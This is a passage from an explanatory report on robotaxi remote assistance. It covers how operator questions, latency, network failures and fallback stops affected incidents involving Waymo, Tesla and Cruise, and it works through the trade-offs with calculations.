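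How sure the vehicle needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a company counts passing an active school bus as 1,000 times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below about one in 1,000. If the software starts with a 70% chance that they are on, a single "No" from an operator is enough only if operators wrongly answer "No" no more than about once in every 2,300 cases where the signals are on. Waymo has not said whether its ADS weighs answers this way, or how sure the software was about the bus in Austin.

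### How a question can produce a wrong answer

The Austin question combined two questions. An operator could answer "No" because the vehicle was not a school bus, because its signals were off, or because no signals were visible on the screen. The robotaxi should behave differently when the signals are off than when they are out of view, but "No" covers both cases. The NTSB has not said whether the operator could have chosen "can't tell".

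The question also didn't state the consequence of the answer. An operator deciding whether a light looks "active" may not think about a child crossing in front of a moving car, particularly if the screen doesn't mention that answering "No" will let the vehicle proceed. Asking "Is it safe to pass this bus?" would make the stakes clearer but give the operator more of the driving decision. Factual questions fit the industry's definition of remote assistance, under which the ADS remained the driver in Austin, even though the car moved only after the operator replied.

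Quick replies can make this worse. Waymo says its operators answer within seconds on average, which keeps passengers and traffic moving. An operator looking for a flashing lamp has to watch for at least one full flash, then check that nothing is blocking the view. A company that judges operators mainly on speed gives them a reason to skip that check and not rewind the footage. The public accounts don't include the handling time in Austin or any information on whether Waymo sets targets for it.

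The scene can also change after the picture reaches the operator. A bus may pull up with its red lights off and turn them on two seconds later. An operator who then answers "No" from the earlier picture would be wrong, even though the answer matches the picture. This delay could explain the mistake in Austin only if the operator's pictures were taken before the signals were active.

Permission from people at the roadside can go out of date in the same way. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. The article mentions no remote operator, but the problem is similar. A vehicle needs a rule for when permission ends, so that it does not keep following an instruction when it can no longer see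 the conditions that justified it. A company could label each answer with the time of the picture it was based on, and cancel the answer if the lights, the stop arm or nearby people change before the car moves.

These weaknesses matter more when one answer can release a stopped vehicle. The Waymo car had stopped where the law required it to. Without a reply, it would presumably have stayed there, and a "Yes" would have confirmed the stop. The operator gave the only answer that could create a new danger.

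### Four ways to handle doubt

A company can change what operators report, what they see, how many of them must agree, or what the car does when nobody is sure.

| Choice | Mistake it makes less likely | Mistake it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the operator sees | Treating hidden signals as signals that are off | Misreading the picture | Longer answers and a more complicated screen |
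| Show live video | Missing a flash or a change in the scene | Looking at the wrong thing | More data, and time spent watching |
| Require a second operator | One person's slip | Errors from a picture that misleads both people | More staff time and more needless waits |
| Stay stopped on any doubt | Releasing the car wrongly | Stopping where the car is itself a hazard | Delay and blocked roads |

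Asking the operator for a description would work well for the school bus. Instead of answering "Yes" or "No", the operator could mark the red lights as on, off or not visible, and do the same for the stop arm. This would give the ADS the observation it lacked, and the ADS would then apply the traffic rule it already has. A typed description would carry more detail, but the company would need software to interpret it, and that software could make mistakes. A short set of buttons is quicker, but it works only if the designers have included the right options.

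Live video helps with flashing lights because it shows the whole cycle. It would also let an operator see the stop arms again after passing cars had moved away. But the operator in Austin may already have had live video, so it may not be enough to ensure a correct answer.

Using the earlier figures, if two operators each make mistakes 5% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that the signals are on after two "No" answers is about 0.6%, compared with 11% after one. But both operators usually see the same pictures, so a misleading picture can fool both. If that happens on one question in 100, and each operator still errs 5% of the time overall, the chance is about 3%. Neither result meets the one-in-1,000 standard. When the signals are off, requiring two "No" answers also raises the share of needless waits from 5% to almost 10%. A company could limit the extra staff time by asking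 for a second opinion only when an answer would release a car from a legally required stop.

When the ADS's reading of a school bus is uncertain, keeping the car stopped is the safest response, and the delay usually ends when the children have boarded and the bus pulls away. The ADS could wait and ask the operator only if the bus stayed unusually long. This would spare operators many of the questions on which a hurried "No" does the most harm.

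Staying stopped can put other people at risk. During a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to the scene, and a police officer got in and drove the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The cars that waited for confirmation at San Francisco's dark traffic lights also held up traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that engineers should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He considers a system properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help, in contrast to a vehicle that simply pauses.

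The priority-vehicle feature behind Waymo's recall shows how hard it is to program when a car should stay stopped and when it should proceed. The feature was meant to reduce the problems that stopped cars cause for buses and emergency vehicles, but it led cars to drive past school buses. A single rule for every stop would sometimes make cars block other vehicles or proceed when they should wait, so the default has to depend on where the car is and what it is unsure about.

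A bus can also transmit the status of its own signals, which gives the car evidence independent of its cameras and the operator. School Bus Fleet reported in October 2026 that HAAS Alert, a road-safety company, lets bus fleets send in-vehicle alerts to approaching drivers. A robotaxi that received such an alert could reject the operator's mistaken "No". This works only for buses with the equipment, and a missing alert would not prove that a bus's signals were off.

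### Other answers, wrong and right

Another case that people cite as wrong remote advice happened in San Francisco in January 2024. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024) reproduces the crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA. A Waymo car stopped at a junction, then started forward while its light was still red. It detected a moped crossing its path and braked to a stop. The moped rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. Neither the rider nor the moped touched the car, and Waymo reported no injuries.

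Commentary on the incident blames a remote operator, but Waymo's report does not mention one and records only that the ADS was engaged. The case is therefore weak evidence about remote advice. It is more useful for showing what obstacle detection can and cannot do after a car wrongly leaves a stop. The ADS detected the moped and avoided hitting it, but the rider had already needed to brake on a wet road, so collision checks do not prevent every harm caused by misreading a signal.

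A remote operator helped after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The operator, who was in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

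The operator could do nothing about the collision, but the emergency call was valuable, and in the Cruise crash a bystander had to make it. Directing the car to the kerb was also useful because it cleared the lane, and it was reasonable because the girl had walked away from the car. The same instruction would have been dangerous in the Cruise crash because a woman was underneath the vehicle. An operator needs to know where the injured person is before moving a car after a collision.

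These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate for remote advice, because a wrong answer may lead to a citation or an investigation, while a correct one usually leaves no public record. Even wrong answers can go unnoticed. Koopman points out that the school-bus reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars.

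Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman cites a rough estimate that their violation rate may be ten times worse. Both claims are about the cars' overall behaviour, so neither shows how often operators answer correctly.

Reviewers could measure that directly by auditing a sample of past questions about buses whose signals were on and comparing each answer with what the bus was actually doing. If they found no mistakes in *n* answers, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 3/*n*. To support the rate of one in 2,300 from the earlier example, they would need about 7,000 answers without a mistake.

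Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so it may be able to collect a sample of that size, depending on how often those encounters lead to a question. The reviewers would also need a record of the signals independent of the images the operator saw, which the cameras on school buses could provide in Austin.

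## Working out how much delay is tolerable

How much delay is tolerable depends on whether the car is waiting for advice or a remote operator is steering it. If the operator is steering, it also depends on the car's speed and how much room it has.

### Where the time goes

Every step between the camera and the brakes adds some delay, though people often use "latency" for the trip across the network alone. Motional told Senator Markey's staff that information takes 300 milliseconds (ms) to travel from its vehicles to its operators and 80 ms to travel back, a round trip of 380 ms. The table divides that total in an invented but plausible way and adds one second for the operator to react.

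| Step | What takes the time | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Exposing the picture and reading it out | 30 ms |
| Encoding | Compressing the video | 50 ms |
| Network, vehicle to operator | Mobile network, internet, company servers | 120 ms |
| Buffer | Holding early pictures so that the video plays smoothly | 60 ms |
| Decoding | Unpacking the video | 20 ms |
| Display | Refreshing the screen | 20 ms |
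| Operator | Noticing, deciding, moving a hand or foot | 1,000 ms |
| Workstation | Reading the pedal or button | 10 ms |
| Network, operator to vehicle | The same route in reverse | 40 ms |
| Vehicle | Checking the command and starting to brake | 30 ms |

Video takes longer to send than a command because it contains far more data, and because mobile networks usually give a device less capacity for sending than for receiving. Engineers can speed up the video by compressing it more, but this loses detail. In its letter to Markey, Nuro said its system adapts to network conditions and reduces buffering, which keeps the total delay to "a few hundred milliseconds".

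At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres every second. If something appears in front of it, the car travels about 6.2 metres in the 1.38 seconds before it starts to brake. Link delay accounts for 1.7 metres of that and the operator's reaction time for the other 4.5, which a driver in the car with the same reaction time would also cover. Moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, adds another 3.3 metres, so the car needs about 9.5 metres to stop, roughly two car lengths.

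### Typical delays and bad moments

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked for average and worst-case delay figures, and its staff wrote again when the replies were incomplete.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
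| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |

The companies may have timed different things, so their figures can't be used to rank them. Waymo defined latency as the time needed to send a piece of information between the operator and the vehicle, which may leave out the time taken by the camera, the video encoder and the screen. Nuro's "total delay" probably includes more of these steps.

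Markey's office calls Waymo's numbers averages, but Waymo gave medians. Half of all messages take longer than the median, and the median doesn't measure how much longer. Suppose 95% of pictures arrive after 150 ms and the rest take a full second. The median is 150 ms and the mean is about 193 ms. If the late pictures are scattered, the operator sees a slight stutter, but if they come one after another, the operator spends three minutes of every hour looking at the street as it was a second earlier. The median is the same in both cases.

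Markey's office published no definition of "worst case" for May Mobility's 500 ms or Zoox's 333 ms. A mobile connection can drop altogether, which means its delay has no upper limit, so each figure must be the longest delay in some sample, a delay that some high percentage of messages stay below, or the point at which the system times out. Still, May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual delay, so the usual delay would be a poor basis for deciding how fast an operator could safely drive.

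Jitter is variation in delay from one picture to the next. If pictures take between 100 and 220 ms to arrive, the workstation can show each one immediately and let the video stutter, or hold every picture until it is 220 ms old. Holding them makes the video smooth but makes all of it as late as the slowest picture. With a shorter buffer, the workstation has to skip pictures that arrive too late, and the video freezes for an instant. A longer freeze is hard to spot when the car has stopped, because a frozen picture of a quiet street looks the same as a live one. Showing the picture's age next to the video would reveal the freeze.

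Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo wrote that its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart yet have the same latency, and that the network route matters much more than physical distance. Markey's staff replied that Waymo's own figures for the Philippines undermine this argument. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so an extra 1,000 miles adds about 8 ms, which would not show in a figure rounded to 150 ms. A straight cable across the 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila would add about 55 ms. Distance therefore explains at least half of the extra 100 ms, and indirect routes and equipment probably explain the rest.

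The companies also largely avoided Markey's questions about how long a person takes to start dealing with a request after a vehicle sends it, and how long the vehicle takes to respond once the person acts. Only Waymo came close to answering, giving an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. Aurora gave no times, and Interiano replied that the truck's safety should not depend on whether a remote specialist responds at all.

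### Driving through a delay

The most often cited limit for remote driving is 300 ms. Markey's office takes it from *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*, a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, and describes it as a delay that can make remote driving dangerous. The office does not specify whether the 300 ms is one-way or a round trip, or how fast the vehicles were going. If it is a round trip, Waymo's American centres are right at the limit and its Philippine centres are well over it, but both are under it if it is one-way. Exceeding the limit would not show that Waymo's service is dangerous, because its operators don't drive the cars. Tesla's operators sometimes do, but Tesla did not disclose its latency.

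A single limit also doesn't suit every speed. In 300 ms a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph, so a delay that is harmless in an empty car park could be too long on a city street.

Delay affects steering as well as stopping. Suppose a driver corrects the car's sideways position in proportion to the error they can see. If *y* is the distance from the intended line, *k* is the strength of the correction and *τ* is the total delay, then

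d*y*/d*t* = −*k* · *y*(*t* − *τ*)

The car returns to its line without overshooting if *kτ*, the correction strength times the delay, is at most about 0.37. Above that it swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 the swings keep growing. Following a visible line takes less time than reacting to a surprise, so 0.25 seconds is a reasonable assumption for the lag of a driver in the car. That driver can use a correction strength of up to about 1.5 per second without overshooting. Adding 0.38 seconds for the link reduces the limit to about 0.6. A remote operator who steers like an ordinary driver will therefore overshoot until they learn to correct much more gently.

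This model is simplified, since real drivers look ahead and anticipate, but it explains why a speed cap helps with steering as well as braking. At lower speeds, the same turn of the wheel moves the car sideways more slowly, which reduces *k*.

A predictive display tries to compensate for the delay by using the car's speed and steering angle to draw an outline on the old picture, showing where the car will be when the next command takes effect. At 10 mph, with the assumed 380 ms round trip, the outline would be about 1.7 metres ahead of where the car was when the camera took the picture. This works well for the car's own movement, which the software can calculate, but is much less reliable for other people. A pedestrian walks about 40 centimetres during the 300 ms that the picture takes to arrive, and may also stop or turn round.

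The display also needs an accurate age for each picture. If it corrects for 300 ms and the picture is 500 ms old, the outline is about 90 centimetres out of place at 10 mph. It can't show an obstacle that the cameras didn't capture. Tesla did not mention a predictive display among the safeguards it described to Markey.

The car could also keep its own obstacle detection and braking active while a person drives it remotely. It would then brake without waiting for the link, but it would still miss anything its software failed to detect. Tesla described a "safety envelope" that limits what remote drivers can do. Its examples were speed, acceleration, connection quality and vehicle health, and did not include automatic braking for obstacles.

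### Advice that goes out of date

A stopped car covers no distance while it waits for advice, so the main effect of delay is lost time. Motional told Markey that its remote interactions typically take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. The scene around the car can still change during the wait, so it matters how old the information is when the car moves.

Suppose the picture takes 150 ms to reach the operator, the operator takes five seconds to answer, and the reply takes another 150 ms. If the operator decides from the first picture, the answer is 5.3 seconds out of date when it reaches the vehicle. In that time a pedestrian can walk 7.4 metres, about the width of two lanes. At 250 ms each way the distance would be 7.7 metres. The slower connection adds about 30 centimetres, while the operator's five seconds account for 7 metres. A company would gain more from showing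 live video until the operator replies than from speeding up the link.

The companies have other reasons to care how long operators take. Waymo measures its remote staff on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include how long it takes to connect and resolve a request.

The ADS can wait if a pedestrian walks into the suggested path, but it may miss a change that it cannot interpret. For instance, a roadworker may turn a sign from "slow" to "stop" while the operator's permission is on its way. An ADS that asked for help because it could not read the sign may not notice the change.

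Expiry times would limit this. May Mobility told Markey that its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. It mentioned this under cybersecurity, so the feature may exist mainly to stop an attacker from resending an old message, but it would also block a genuine reply that arrived too late. May Mobility did not say how long a command stays valid. The right limit depends on what the vehicle asked, since advice about a row of cones may hold for several minutes, while permission from a worker with a sign may last only a second or two.

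Some vehicles ask for advice while they are still moving, so the answer has a deadline. Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph detects a closed lane 400 metres ahead. Slowing gently to a stop, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 210 metres, so the truck can wait about six and a half seconds for an answer before it has to start braking. For any vehicle, the time available is the distance to the problem minus the stopping distance, divided by the speed. If the answer doesn't arrive in time, the vehicle has to follow its own plan, which for Aurora's trucks could mean leaving the freeway.

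If a danger develops in tenths of a second, a remote person would be too slow to help even with no network delay. Waymo wrote that requests to its remote staff are not meant for real-time collision avoidance. This weakens the argument from Markey's office that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when a vehicle suddenly gets into danger and needs guidance, which it made in suggesting that May Mobility's 500 ms may be too slow. The office's stronger objection is that companies choose their own limits without publishing any evidence for them. It found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

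Fast communication is also of limited use immediately after a crash. Waymo says it designs collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 ms, and its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not an operator has confirmed it. A person needs longer than 100 ms to look at the scene, so the operator may not be able to stop the car from setting off. In the Cruise crash, the car dragged the woman during this kind of pullover. Waymo did not explain in its letter how its cars check that nobody is underneath before they move.

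### Tesla's speed limits and the five collisions

Tesla told Markey that its operators can take control at 2 mph or less, if the ADS grants access, and that the system then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla gave a stricter rule, that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary. The system also checks the connection quality before it accepts commands. Tesla did not disclose what quality it requires, or what the car does if the connection worsens after the car starts moving.

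Starting from a standstill gives the operator time to look around, but the car can then reach a speed at which delay matters. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road is much more restrictive, letting a specially trained operator prompt the car to move forward only a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, the company had used it only in training. At that speed, the assumed 380 ms delay would add about 34 centimetres of travel. Fixed steering also avoids the overshooting problem, because the operator isn't making continuous corrections.

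Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* gives the speeds in the first three Tesla collisions under remote control, and UA.News gives those for the two in August. The distances below use the same assumed delays as before because Tesla's actual delays are unknown.

| Collision | Reported speed | Distance travelled during link delay | Distance including one second of reaction |
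|---|---|---|---|
| Metal fence, Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | 1.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Construction barrier, Austin, January 2026 | 9 mph | 1.5 m | 5.6 m |
| Tree stump, Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | 34 cm | 1.2 m |
| Parked SUV, Dallas, August 2026 | 0.4 mph | 7 cm | 25 cm |
| Dumpster, Austin, August 2026 | 1 mph | 17 cm | 62 cm |

Delay could have contributed to the two faster collisions. In the first, the operator accelerated and turned left before hitting the fence. A delayed picture would have shown the car turned less far than it really was, which could have led the operator to keep turning too long. The operator may also simply have chosen the wrong path or misjudged the distance.

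Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor and no passengers. A monitor sees the road without network delay. Engadget says the monitors were behind the wheel, where they could have braked, but a monitor in the front passenger seat would have had no pedals. The accounts don't establish whether either monitor tried to stop the car.

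The Houston collision is the hardest to blame on delay. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Tesla's account, in which the car had stopped on a dead-end road and entered a grassy slope while receiving remote support. The operator kept trying to recover it and hit a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. A faster connection would have delivered the same picture of the grass sooner, with the stump still hidden. It is unclear from Tesla's account whether the operator was already driving when the car left the road.

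Electrek compares the Houston recovery with the job for which Waymo built its tool. The situations differ, but the comparison shows that a speed cap can't prevent every collision, since the Tesla was already travelling at 2 mph when it hit the stump.

In Dallas, the car was trying to get between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. At 0.4 mph, it would have travelled a metre only if the delay was about 5.6 seconds. Seven centimetres of travel could matter if the gap was only a few centimetres wider than the car, but an operator who could see how tight it was should have stopped well before the gap got that small. A poor view of the space beside the car, or a misjudged gap, is therefore a better explanation than delay. The same probably applies to the dumpster, which the car hit at 1 mph while passing between it and a utility pole.

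Tesla could test these explanations, because it says it logs all remote actions. An investigator would find the first picture that showed the car heading for the object, then check when that picture reached the operator's screen and when the operator braked. If the operator reacted promptly and the car still hit the object, delay may have caused the collision. Rerunning the calculation without the link delay would show whether the car would have stopped in time. If the operator never braked, the cause is more likely the view or the operator's judgement.

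NHTSA's records support the count of five, but the cases take some care to find. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, checked data covering crashes up to September and still found five among 43 Tesla robotaxi reports. Tesla had listed a remote operator in the driver-type field for only three of them. The other two could be identified only from the written accounts, which Tesla had kept confidential until May 2026. Tesla also reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, so anyone who searches by that field will mistake them for crashes in which the ADS was driving.

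Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. This fits the companies' statements that they don't drive cars remotely, but we can't tell from this whether their operators would do it better than Tesla's.

Tesla doesn't disclose how many times its remote operators have taken over, so we can't calculate a collision rate per takeover from the five collisions. Three of them happened after Tesla began running cars without safety monitors in January 2026. If operators took over 30 times in those cars, one takeover in ten ended in a collision. If they took over 3,000 times, one in 1,000 did. Motorhead estimates that the driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles through September, which works out to roughly one such collision every 650,000 miles. Collisions per mile would fall if the cars got stuck less often, even if the remote driving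 got no better.

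## Checking what happens when the connection fails

A remote operator can usually manage with a steady delay of a few hundred milliseconds, but the delay on a mobile connection varies. Connections tend to slow down before they drop, and a car can still count as connected while its operator watches video that is several seconds old. The operator's value as a backup therefore depends on how often the link becomes too slow or drops, whether a second network would fail at the same time, and what the car does when nobody can reach it.

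### How a link gets worse before it drops

A mobile mast splits its capacity among all the phones and vehicles nearby. Carriers devote most of that capacity to downloads, but a robotaxi that needs help has to upload video. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured speeds on the three big American carriers from a moving car in Minneapolis. Average download speeds ranged from 263 to 570 megabits per second, and average upload speeds from 47 to 78.

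One camera needed about 8 Mbps, so four cameras would use 32 Mbps, or about two-thirds of AT&T's average upload speed. Raw data from one lidar needed 277 Mbps, more than the peak upload speed of any of the carriers. A robotaxi can send a list of detected objects instead, which takes far less data but leaves out anything the software missed.

Connection speed also depends on where the car is. When buildings or distance weaken the signal, the network sends data more slowly so that more of it arrives intact, and the car resends whatever is damaged. With video from three cameras, the average network delay for each picture was about 400 milliseconds in good radio conditions and 770 in poor ones.

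A moving car has to switch from one cell, the area that one antenna serves, to the next. During these handovers the delay per picture rose from 48 to 89 ms, then settled slightly below its earlier level. On corners, which a robotaxi turns often when circling the block to find its passenger, the car sometimes switched to a new cell and back within 15 seconds, raising the delay by 56% to 85%.

Even a small shortfall in capacity can build into a long delay. If the cameras produce 8 Mbps and the network can carry only 6, then after 30 seconds 60 megabits are waiting in the car, and a new picture takes ten seconds to get through the queue, even though the car never disconnects. Fezeu and colleagues saw delays build up in this way, and in one drive the delay per picture rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds. Video software can respond by lowering the picture quality, but WebRTC, a widely used system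 for live video, took about ten seconds to react to a sudden drop in capacity.

Some failures give almost no warning. A car entering a tunnel can lose its signal within a second or two. If a company's server fails, every car that relies on it loses contact at the same moment, even those with a perfect signal.

### How often the link falls short

The Minneapolis team drove three loops around the city centre about 70 times over roughly six months, including in both rush hours. Each loop was 4 to 6 kilometres long, for a total of between 280 and 420 kilometres. The team counted a picture as late if it was not ready to display within 100 ms of leaving the camera. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, set that limit for remote driving. The results below are for T-Mobile, which had the lowest average delay of the three carriers.

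| Video sent | Does the software adapt to the network? | Late pictures | Equivalent per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, original video | No | 29.2% | 17.5 minutes |
| One camera, compressed video | No | 0.5% | 18 seconds |
| Three cameras | No | 13% | 7.8 minutes |
| Three cameras | Yes | 3.6% | 2.2 minutes |

Compression makes the biggest difference. The hourly figures don't show whether the late pictures were scattered or came in one block.

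These results may not carry over directly to a commercial robotaxi. The team sent its data through Samsung phones connected to the car's computer, and a vehicle with roof antennas could get a better signal. But the receiving server was in the same region as the car, while some of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines.

Video can be slow even when the network is working well. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) drove a Kia Soul remotely over 5G. Video took an average of 202 ms to get from camera to screen, missing the 100 ms target, although a message took only 47 ms to cross the network and return. Most of the delay therefore came from the equipment at either end.

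That target is stricter than remote assistance requires. Nuro's reported delay of a few hundred milliseconds would miss it, but a stationary car can easily wait that long for an operator's guidance about a row of cones. How often the delay reaches several seconds matters more.

Coverage maps don't show how much a connection's delay varies. *Quality of Coverage (QoC)* (2025) reports about 4,200 speed tests on nine phones at 52 locations in one American community. At a fifth of the locations, the round-trip delay in the slowest tenth of tests was at least 100 ms longer than usual. A company that checks a street once, on a quiet afternoon, could easily miss these delays.

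### Why two carriers may fail together

Fitting a car with modems for two carriers looks like a solution because the carriers' weak spots differ. *An Evidence-Based Decision Framework for Retiring Roadside Traveler Information Infrastructure* (2026) compares T-Mobile, Verizon and AT&T on four road corridors, using a score based on signal strength, quality and noise. T-Mobile met the chosen standard in 73.1% of 3,723 short stretches of road, Verizon in 57.1% and AT&T in 54.0%. The best carrier also depended on the road. Verizon had the highest average on one corridor, but more than half its readings on another were low.

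A second carrier helps only where its signal is good and the first one's is poor. T-Mobile fell short in 26.9% of the stretches and Verizon in 42.9%. If their weak spots were unrelated, both would fall short in about 11.5% of the stretches. If Verizon was weak everywhere that T-Mobile was, both would fall short in 26.9%, and adding a Verizon modem to a T-Mobile one would not help. The separate figures for each carrier are compatible with either case.

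Connections through two carriers may fail together because the carriers can share antenna sites. Around Aalborg in Denmark, two carriers share about 45% of their sites, according to *Data-Driven Adaptive Resource Allocation for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026). On the study's test route, every 5G site that the second carrier used also held the first carrier's equipment. A hill that blocks one carrier's signal from a shared site will probably block the other's. Both carriers' equipment may also depend on the same power supply and fibre cable, so a single fault could disconnect both.

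Carriers with separate masts can still fail for the same reason. A festival crowd can overload every network at once. A power cut can affect masts across a whole district, and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Using two carriers also doesn't help if both deliver the car's data to the same company server and that server fails.

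How the car uses its two connections also affects delay. In an example from Fezeu and colleagues, a car that switched between T-Mobile and Verizon kept the delay under 100 ms for nearly every picture. The Danish researchers were more doubtful about switching, because the other connection may be just as bad when both use antennas on the same mast. They found that sending the same data over both connections when needed still reduced the longest delays, since brief interruptions didn't always hit both at once. The findings may differ because the Minneapolis test was in the city centre and the Danish one was on a rural route with shared masts, though the Minneapolis result is a single example. Sending data twice also puts more load on masts that may already be busy.

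A robotaxi company could have its cars record the quality of both connections every second, then report how often both were too poor to use at the same time. Separate reliability figures for each carrier can't show this, even if they are high.

### What the car does when it loses contact

In their letters to Senator Markey, the companies describe similar safe stops but give different reasons for them. Waymo's cars are designed to look for a suitable place to stop if the connection becomes too unstable, and they can drive on to reach it. Nuro's cars have several backups for the connection and come to a safe state if all contact is lost. Motional stops its cars out of caution and to keep track of the fleet, so a car may stop even when it could safely drive on.

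Zoox wrote that its ADS can "fully operate" without a connection to its remote team, but this does not establish whether the car would finish a trip after losing contact. None of these four companies said how long a connection must be down before the car reacts. Markey had asked for written policies covering failed connections, but Waymo and May Mobility withheld theirs as confidential.

How long a car waits after losing contact before it brakes can decide whether it gets stuck. A robotaxi travelling at 25 mph would cross a 200-metre stretch with no signal in about 18 seconds. If it started to brake after ten seconds without contact, it would stop about 130 metres in, 70 metres short of where the signal returns. If it waited 20 seconds, it would get through and regain contact before braking. The drawback of a longer wait is that the car keeps driving with no human help available if it meets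 a problem.

A rule that stops the car whenever the link fails makes it an obstacle just when a remote operator can't suggest a way out, and every other car in the affected area may stop too. The rule has a purpose, since a car without a connection could later meet something it can't handle. But that might never happen, and stopping in a traffic lane is certain to block it.

Losing contact is harder to handle when the car is already waiting for an operator's answer. A car driving normally can look for a parking space, but one that stopped because it couldn't tell whether it was allowed to pass a lorry may find no acceptable route. Its safest available action may then be to stay in the lane, so a promise to pull over is less reassuring in this situation than it sounds. Motional's letter covers a connection lost during a request for help, but the vehicle may still end up staying where it was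 when it requested help.

Control rooms are easier to duplicate than mobile networks. Waymo has four and says work moves automatically to another if one fails. Zoox has several, and Tesla's Palo Alto control room backs up the one in Austin. Motional and May Mobility each operate from a single location. Extra control rooms protect against a fire alarm or power cut at one of them, but not against the failure of a system they all use to reach the cars.

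### When Cruise's cars lost contact

Cruise had several connection failures before the 2023 crash that led California to suspend its driverless permits. On the evening of 18 May 2022 the company lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, speak to passengers, or remotely steer stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars "were able to move over" using their fallback systems, but the documents described them as stopped in the street.

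Over 90 minutes on the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server and became disabled. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) said that up to 20 of them stood at one junction for about two hours. At another junction, near Golden Gate Park, stopped Cruise cars boxed in a paratransit bus and a driver interviewed by WIRED. The driver escaped by driving over the kerb of the central reservation. Cruise recovered the cars partly through remote assistance and partly by sending staff to them, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours*.

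These cars were in many parts of the city, so a local gap in mobile coverage would not explain the stoppage. A second carrier would not have helped if both carriers connected to the same server. Cruise told WIRED that it programmed its cars to pull over and turn on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem, yet some had stopped in crosswalks. An anonymous Cruise employee had already written to the California Public Utilities Commission that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed a tow truck to recover them.

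The best-known stoppage came on Friday 11 August 2023, the day after the commission had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service across the city. Shortly after 11 p.m., about ten Cruise cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach. The blockage reportedly lasted 15 to 20 minutes. In a filing asking the commission to suspend the approval, San Francisco (2023) said that Cruise blamed the stoppage on connection problems between the cars and its remote staff, and on "bandwidth constraints" caused by a music festival.

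The festival was Outside Lands, in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles from North Beach. A Cruise manager texted a city supervisor that it had affected mobile connections and the remote staff's ability to route cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. Police gave the same cause in the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). The explanation is plausible but unproven, since neither Cruise nor the police runs a mobile network, and Transport Topics' *San Francisco Wants Halt to Cruise, Waymo Expansion Ruling* says the company "initially blamed" the festival.

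It is also incomplete, because a crowd in the park would not normally overload a mast four miles away. The two areas may have shared equipment deeper in the carrier's network, or people leaving the festival may have moved the load to other parts of the city. Cars stuck near the park could also have kept Cruise's staff busy. SFist (2023) quotes a social media user who heard on an emergency scanner that all the company's field staff were occupied and that North Beach would have to wait.

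The stopped cars could have added to the network congestion. When Fezeu and colleagues had two vehicles send lidar data at once, each got about half the capacity and the median delay more than doubled. Ten cars in the same few streets, each sending video from four cameras at 8 Mbps, would need 320 Mbps, at least four times the average upload speed one car achieved in Minneapolis. Cruise may have compressed its video much more heavily, but demand would still have grown with each car that stopped.

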